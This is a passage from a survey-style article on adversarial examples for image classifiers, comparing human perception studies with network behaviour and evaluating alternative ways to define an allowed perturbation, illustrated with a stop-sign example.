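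Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, and no time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, one altered towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck". People had to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others, so a general preference for the sharper or cleaner copy couldn't explain the results.

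Averaged over the four sizes of change, people chose the predicted copy about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At 2 steps they chose it 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The bias in people is reliable but tiny. People made few errors when they classified single altered pictures, even at 16 steps, so the changes slightly affected what the pictures resembled without changing how people classified them.

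Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The researchers altered the pictures using networks trained to resist attacks. At an L2 size of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

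Several comparisons show that the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. Random noise of the same L2 size and changes made with an ordinary network both left people's categories stable. Blending in a real picture of the intended animal had no effect within this budget. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

An L2 size of 30 is small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130. But spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by about 20 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which is clearly visible. Gaziv and colleagues show that people can see a different animal after a change that is modest in L2, but they don't show that people fail to notice the change.

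Forced choices can exaggerate the agreement between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people could anticipate how networks would label many kinds of adversarial image, including some that looked like television static. But Dujmović and colleagues found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak, and that it dropped to near chance when they controlled the choice of images and answers. People seemed to make educated guesses from features such as colour. Guessing is less likely to explain Gaziv and colleagues' result, because the noise and the ordinary network's changes had little effect in the same task.

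### Why one budget can't serve three tasks

A budget separates altered images that are close enough to the original from those that are too far from it. The same distance can therefore work for two tasks only if both allow the same cutoff.

Swapping black and white in an image of a handwritten 3 makes it look very different, but it is still a 3. Redrawing one stroke changes its appearance less but can turn it into a 5. If d measures how different two images look, any limit ε on d that allows the swap also allows the redrawn stroke. So no ε allows all the changes that preserve the digit and excludes those that alter it, however we rescale d.

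Discrimination can also differ from the other two. People often notice a change and still name the same animal. Conversely, a change that sways only 52% of comparisons, well below the usual 75% discrimination threshold, still affects people's answers slightly.

Even the strictest budget, which allows only changes that nobody can detect, would preserve the label nearly always but not everywhere. As with the grey patches, a long series of pictures could turn a cat into a dog although nobody can tell any picture from the next. If every picture has exactly one label, the label must change somewhere in the series, so two indistinguishable pictures must have different labels.

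In practice, people hesitate and disagree about labels near such a boundary. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studied this with images made to lie on the boundaries between a network's classes. The more divided people's answers were, the longer they took to respond. Elsayed and colleagues also describe a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog, and a change of only 8 steps made it look more like one. A budget that is safe for a typical photograph may therefore be too large for an ambiguous one.

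### Do violations between different objects matter for tiny changes?

Tversky's best-known violations of the metric axioms involve clearly different things, such as countries. His results may not carry over to differences as small as those between a photo of a panda and an adversarially perturbed copy.

Violations of the triangle inequality probably matter less at this scale. The coincidence effect depends on people noticing that two things match exactly on one attribute, and near the threshold they can't tell an exact match from a close one. The example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia depends on people switching from comparing geography to comparing politics, but a photograph and its altered copy are alike in nearly every respect, so people have little reason to switch. Laub and colleagues' experiment with ambiguous faces suggests that ambiguous pictures may again be an exception.

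Asymmetry is harder to dismiss because, in Tversky's contrast model, a faint added pattern keeps the same relative asymmetry however faint it becomes. A local metric that varies smoothly between images predicts instead that the relative asymmetry shrinks as the change gets smaller. For example, suppose perceptual sensitivity is 10% higher at one image than at another a distance of 1 away, and changes steadily in between. The measured size of a change of 1 then differs by 10% depending on which end we measure it from, but that of a change of 0.01 differs by only about 0.1%. An experiment could test these predictions by adding faint patterns to pictures and reversing which version people treat as the reference.

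The proofs also involve large distances even when the perturbations are small, because the separation theorem relies on the distance between a cat and a dog.

Violations of the metric axioms can't explain why a small distance doesn't guarantee the same label. L2 and L∞ satisfy every axiom, and people still see a different digit or animal after some changes within the perturbation budget.

### Beyond the budget

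Even when the budget is small enough to preserve the label, a network's robustness within it is little evidence of how the network will classify images outside it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested such images with 60 people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that robust networks disagreed about, with one network confidently choosing, say, "lion" and another "race car". Participants then chose between the same two labels.

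The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other participants predicted those choices at least 85% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be about 50%, because the two networks being compared always disagreed and each human answer matched exactly one of them. The informative result is that no network scored much higher than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a network whose predictions matched people's would have scored at least 85.5%.

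Seventeen other robust networks provide better evidence because they weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people significantly more often. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were chosen to make robust networks disagree.

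Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that networks are fragile because they accept far too many images as examples of each class. They consider the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimate its dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

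(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so images can vary along 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many of these dimensions a set of images extends along. It was about 3,060 for the images a standard network assigned to a class, and about 10 for real photographs of that class. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If the images a network calls cats extend in nearly every direction, every dog picture is likely to be close to one of them.

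In their simple model, the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d placed at random among images with D colour values between 0 and 1. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds an average of 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image. With D = 3,072, the expected squared distance is about 500 if d is small and about 50 if the ellipsoid extends in every direction.

The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional sets, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. Images sampled from most of the sets looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

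The comparison with people is much weaker, because the figure of 10 describes photographs, not people's judgements. People accept many images that nobody would photograph. Gaziv and colleagues found that moderate random noise leaves people's categories stable, so the set of images that people call cats extends at least a little way in every direction. The participation ratio of photographs doesn't measure this. A set can also have a high dimension but a small volume, so the dimensions alone don't show how many more images a network accepts than people do.

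The estimate for networks depends on the sampling method too. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until the network's confidence was high. The least robust networks needed very little adjustment, so the samples stayed close to the starting noise. That noise varies in all 3,072 directions, so a ratio near the maximum is unsurprising. A robust network requires larger adjustments, which could lower the ratio even if dimension has no effect on robustness.

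The noise images are still good evidence that networks confidently accept pictures people would reject, which is the excessive invariance Jacobsen and colleagues described. Researchers could test whether high dimension causes fragility by training networks specifically to reduce that dimension and seeing whether they become harder to attack.

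## How can a perturbation be defined without a single perceptual metric?

Researchers can define a perturbation without a single perceptual metric by stating directly which changes should not matter. They can compare such definitions by asking whether each one captures the intended sense of "should not matter", whether anyone can measure if a particular change meets it, and whether anyone can prove that a model withstands every change it allows.

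The running example is a photograph of a stop sign, 224 pixels square, changed in three separate ways. The first change puts a white sticker over 100 pixels of the red surface. The second rotates the whole picture by 3 degrees. The third adds faint noise that moves every colour value up or down by 4 steps out of 255. A driver should still stop in all three cases.

### The norm ball as a test problem

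A norm ball contains every image within ε of the original under a pixel distance such as L∞. Gilmer and colleagues write that Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed testing models on these images as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. The ball is practical because one label covers every image in it, so a program can test a model on images that nobody has labelled.

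On this view, the ball only has to exclude harmful changes, which it does if ε is small enough to preserve the label. It can leave out some harmless changes too. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) takes a similar approach, using an L∞ budget of 8 steps, and does not claim that the changes are invisible. The changed images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 from the originals, compared with 0.006 for high-quality JPEG compression and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing.

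The definition doesn't require symmetry or the triangle inequality, but L∞ has both, so the proofs about certified radii and separated classes apply. No other definition discussed here works as well for measurement and proof.

Solutions have mostly not carried over as hoped. Gilmer and colleagues took a network trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3 on handwritten digits and altered only the background, leaving each digit readable. The network misclassified every altered picture. A cruder attack that drew a line across the picture at a random angle typically needed about six tries to cause an error.

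### Do attackers need to stay close to an original?

Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that the ball describes any real attacker. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that looks like a real face to the guards, and a thief unlocking a stolen phone can show it anything. In the last two cases, the attacker may have no original image to stay close to.

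Closeness does matter in some more recent work. Some people alter their own pictures before publishing them to stop image generators from learning to imitate their face or artistic style, and they want the pictures to look unchanged. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) and *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* (2024) develop such protection. Closeness is still a preference rather than a strict requirement, since an artist might accept slightly visible noise for better protection.

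The usual reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that small-norm robustness is still useful for diagnosing a model. Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, argues in it that research on small changes can reveal basic shortcomings of neural networks, whether or not any attacker would use such changes. Changing an answer when the label clearly hasn't changed does show a mistake, but a model's robustness to small changes is only weak evidence about whether it makes other mistakes.

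*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested one such inference by making large, visible changes that left a network's answer the same but made the picture hard to recognise. On small photographs, the attacked network stayed 100% accurate while a second network fell to 48.5%. Training against small attacks did not help. Robustness to small changes also had almost no correlation with resistance to large ones, but this second result means little because the attack succeeded against nearly every model, leaving hardly any resistance to predict. The evidence about people is thin, because the second network stood in for them and only five people took part in a pilot.

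### Sets of allowed transformations

A transformation set lists the permitted operations, such as rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of a few pixels. Pixel distances are a poor measure of such changes.

The limits still depend on the task. Rotating an image by 180 degrees turns a 6 into a 9, but a picture of a ball still shows a ball. The list of transformations also needs to be long, because a model may be robust only to those it was trained on. Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggest testing the model on some families of transformations that were held out of training.

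If we know how someone made a change, we can easily check whether it is on the list. Proof is sometimes feasible too. A rotation, for example, has only one number to vary, so we can test 201 angles from −10 to 10 degrees in steps of 0.1. These tests amount to a proof if every picture between two tested angles lies within a certified radius of the picture at one of those two angles.

The definition doesn't require symmetry or the triangle inequality, though some sets of transformations satisfy both. A rotation can be undone by an equal rotation the other way, and the angles of successive rotations add up, so the smallest angle that turns one picture into another behaves like a distance. Cropping isn't symmetric, because nobody can recover the missing edge from the cropped picture.

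### Unrestricted examples judged by people

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) defines an attack without comparing the attacker's picture to an original. It proposes a contest in which a model labels pictures as "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. An attacker may submit any picture, and succeeds if the model confidently answers "bird" when every human judge agrees that the picture clearly shows a bicycle, or vice versa.

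This fits the sense in which a driver doesn't care about a sticker. It also eases the problem that a chain of barely different pictures can lead from one class to another. Somewhere along the chain the judges stop agreeing, and the contest ignores the pictures they disagree on, so two neighbouring pictures don't need opposite labels.

The definition does not use a distance, so it does not require the metric axioms to hold. However, people must judge every attack, which is why Brown and colleagues planned to limit each team to ten a day. One picture can show that a model fails, but nobody can prove that a model succeeds on every unambiguous picture of a bird, so under the proposed rules a defence would win by surviving attacks for 90 days.

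Allowing abstention creates a loophole, because a model has to answer correctly on 80% of a set of ordinary pictures but may abstain on every attack. A model that abstained on all slightly noisy pictures could win, although it would be of little use in a car.

The word "unrestricted" has since taken on a looser meaning. In *Demiguise Attack*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) use it for an attack that starts from an original image and keeps the LPIPS distance from it low. They remark that human similarity judgements may not form a metric, but their attack does not require a metric, only a number it can reduce.

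### People inside the search

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, kept the original image but replaced the distance with a person's choices. Their search works in rounds:

1. A program generates several altered versions of the picture.
2. It hides any version that the network still labels as it labelled the original.
3. A person picks the remaining versions that look closest to the original.
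4. The program generates new versions similar to those choices.

In one setting, the program made four versions in each of 180 rounds, and the person picked two each time. Another setting needed only three rounds, with 20 versions each.

The method requires only that a person can rank images by closeness to one fixed original. The ranking must be consistent, so cycles like those Goldstone and colleagues found would be a problem. The method doesn't require symmetry or the triangle inequality, because it doesn't involve comparing distances from different originals or adding distances together.

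Salamati and colleagues tested whether people agree about similarity by asking 20 of them to pick the five images closest to an original from sets of up to 20. On average, a person's choices differed from the group's average by 0.73 of a choice, while choices based on L1 distance differed from it by 1.18. People therefore agreed with one another somewhat better than with L1, although the test covered only ten originals.

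They also attacked networks trained to resist L∞ changes. For a network trained with a limit of 0.1, a standard one-step attack within that limit succeeded 10% of the time, while the human-guided search succeeded 73.3% of the time. This shows that people can recognise many images beyond the limit that the network gets wrong. It doesn't show that the training failed within the limit, because the search wasn't confined to it.

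The method finds the nearest error, but deciding whether that error is near enough to count requires a separate cutoff. The method also can't certify a model, because a failed search may only mean that the person stopped too soon.

### Budgets from discrimination thresholds

If "should not matter" means that people can't see the change, the budget should be based on what they can see. A common tool is a just-noticeable-difference map, which estimates the smallest visible change at each pixel. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a map that accounts for the brightness of the area and for texture, which hides changes that would stand out on a flat surface. *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* also accounts for the eye's varying sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns.

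Let Jᵢ(x) be the estimated threshold at pixel i of the original. The budget then allows x′ if

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε Jᵢ(x) for every pixel i.

*AdvJND* (2020) builds such coefficients into an L∞ attack. In a picture of trousers, the coefficients moved the noise from the whole image to the edges of the trousers. The attack's success rate was slightly lower with them.

The definition doesn't need a symmetric distance, and the map usually makes the distance asymmetric. Suppose a flat grey patch has a threshold of 2 steps, and adding a pattern of 4 steps raises the threshold to 6. The change is 4/2 = 2 thresholds measured from the flat patch, but 4/6 = 0.67 measured from the patterned one. The triangle inequality can fail too. Going directly from the flat patch to an 8-step pattern is a change of 8/2 = 4 thresholds, but going through the 4-step pattern adds up to only 2 + 0.67 = 2.67. *IAP* (2025),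 an attack that hides a patch in an image, also takes its sensitivity weights from the original image, so its distance need not be symmetric.

Proofs about a single original image are still possible. With the map fixed, the allowed set is a box with a different width for each pixel, which L∞ methods can handle. But a guarantee for one image doesn't carry over to its neighbours in the usual way, because they have different maps.

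The map is also only a model of what people see. It treats pixels mostly one at a time, whereas Sen and colleagues found that visibility depends on how many values change and where. A more direct approach is to measure thresholds for whole transformations. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) did this with natural photographs in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, using the usual 75% level. The threshold was 3.6 ± 1.5 degrees for rotation and 3% for enlargement. They then converted six image distances to a common scale and calculated the thresholds each implied. None matched the human thresholds for all the transformations.

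Other researchers keep one ε for all images and ask people where to set it. Their answers vary widely:

- In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, 26 volunteers saw the original and altered photographs side by side. They identified the altered one 60.8% of the time at 8 steps and 88.3% at 16.
- In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people saw pictures without the originals and called only 42% of those altered by up to 16 steps "perturbed".
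- In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts reviewed physical examples and chose 16 steps as an "imperceivable" level by majority vote.

These studies used different attacks as well as different tasks, so the task alone may not explain the gap. *Pushing the Frontier* also compared four attacks at 16 steps, and participants flagged 84% of the images from one, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Participants had to pick half of the 40 images, all of which were altered, so these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would normally notice them. The ranking still shows that attacks with equal ε can differ in visibility.

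### Directions that change the label

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, define an adversarial perturbation as one that leaves the true label unchanged but makes the model wrong. Visibility doesn't matter. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. The threat of a change δ to image x is

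threat(x, δ) = the largest value of max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u,

where u has length 1 and g(x, u) is the distance from x to the first label change in that direction.

Any perturbation δ with a threat below 1 preserves the label. If δ points in an unsafe direction, a threat below 1 means that δ is too small to reach the point where the label changes. If δ points in a safe direction, moving in that direction never changes the label.

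The threat is not a metric because it is not symmetric and violates the triangle inequality. Suppose images lie on a line and the only label change is at 10. Moving from 0 to 5 has a threat of 0.5, but moving back has a threat of 0. Moving from 0 to 12 has a threat of 1.2, which is more than the sum of the threats from 0 to 11 (1.1) and from 11 to 12 (0).

Calculating g exactly requires knowing the true label of every image, which is what a classifier is supposed to learn. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training images of other classes, so the guarantee is only approximate. The estimated threat can still distinguish between changes of the same L∞ size. In their example, noise, motion blur and stronger colours each change a photograph of a rose hip by 240/255 in L∞ without changing what it shows. All three get lower threat values than an equally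 large change towards another class.

### Paths instead of straight lines

Square-root LPIPS measures a straight line between two lists of network responses. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, measure a path through realistic images instead. An image generator supplies the images along the way, and a network trained to resist attacks measures how much each step changes them. If c(t) is the image at time t, the length of the path is

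∫ √( Σₖ wₖ |dhₖ(c(t))/dt|² ) dt, taken from t = 0 to 1,

where hₖ holds the responses of layer k and wₖ adjusts for the layer's size. A geodesic is a path that can't be shortened by small adjustments. If the realistic images formed a semicircle of radius 1, its two ends would be 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the path.

Zaher and colleagues designed this to explain a classifier's decisions, for example by showing how a cat would have to change for the classifier to call it a dog. They did not propose it as a threat model, but one could define a threat model by limiting the length of the shortest path. This definition wouldn't need the axioms, but the shortest length would satisfy symmetry and the triangle inequality automatically, because reversing a path doesn't change its length, and joining a path from a to b with one from b to c gives a path from a to c. Their reported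 closeness scores don't all have these properties, because some apply the local metric at the original image to the whole change.

The paths change gradually, with an average step of 0.05 on R-LPIPS, compared with 0.83 when the researchers blended the generator's inputs. But the method was built to take small steps in a robust network's responses, and R-LPIPS is a related measure. The researchers collected no human judgements, so it is still unknown whether path length matches perceived difference. The diminishing returns in the colour experiments are a reason to doubt that it does.

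The method also has a limited range. Its network is robust only within an L2 distance of 3 from images like those it was trained on, and Zaher and colleagues warn that the metric may not be meaningful beyond that distance.

### The stop sign under each definition

The table applies each definition to the three changes.

| Definition | Sticker | 3-degree rotation | Faint noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 8 steps | excluded | excluded | allowed |
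| L0 of 1% of pixels | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| Rotations up to 10 degrees | excluded | allowed | excluded |
| Unrestricted, judged by people | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Person in the search | ranked only | ranked only | ranked only |
| Threshold at each pixel | excluded | excluded | depends on the texture |
| Measured thresholds for whole changes | excluded if noticed | allowed | needs its own threshold |
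| Projected displacement | probably allowed | probably allowed | probably allowed |
| Path length | depends on the generator | depends on the generator | probably excluded |

L∞ excludes the rotation because a point 100 pixels from the centre moves by about 5 pixels, which puts red where there was sky. Many people wouldn't notice the rotation, since the average human threshold for noticing one is 3.6 degrees. The sticker changes only 0.2% of the pixels, but most people would see it at once on the flat red surface.

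Projected displacement would exclude the sticker only if the sticker moved the picture far enough towards some other sign. Path length may instead be too strict and exclude even faint noise. A generator of realistic photographs might not be able to produce that exact noise pattern, in which case no path would reach the noisy picture.

Testing a model against each set of perturbations separately misses inputs that combine perturbations from different sets. A stop sign that is rotated and has a sticker on it is outside both the L0 ball and the set of rotations, but a driver should still stop.
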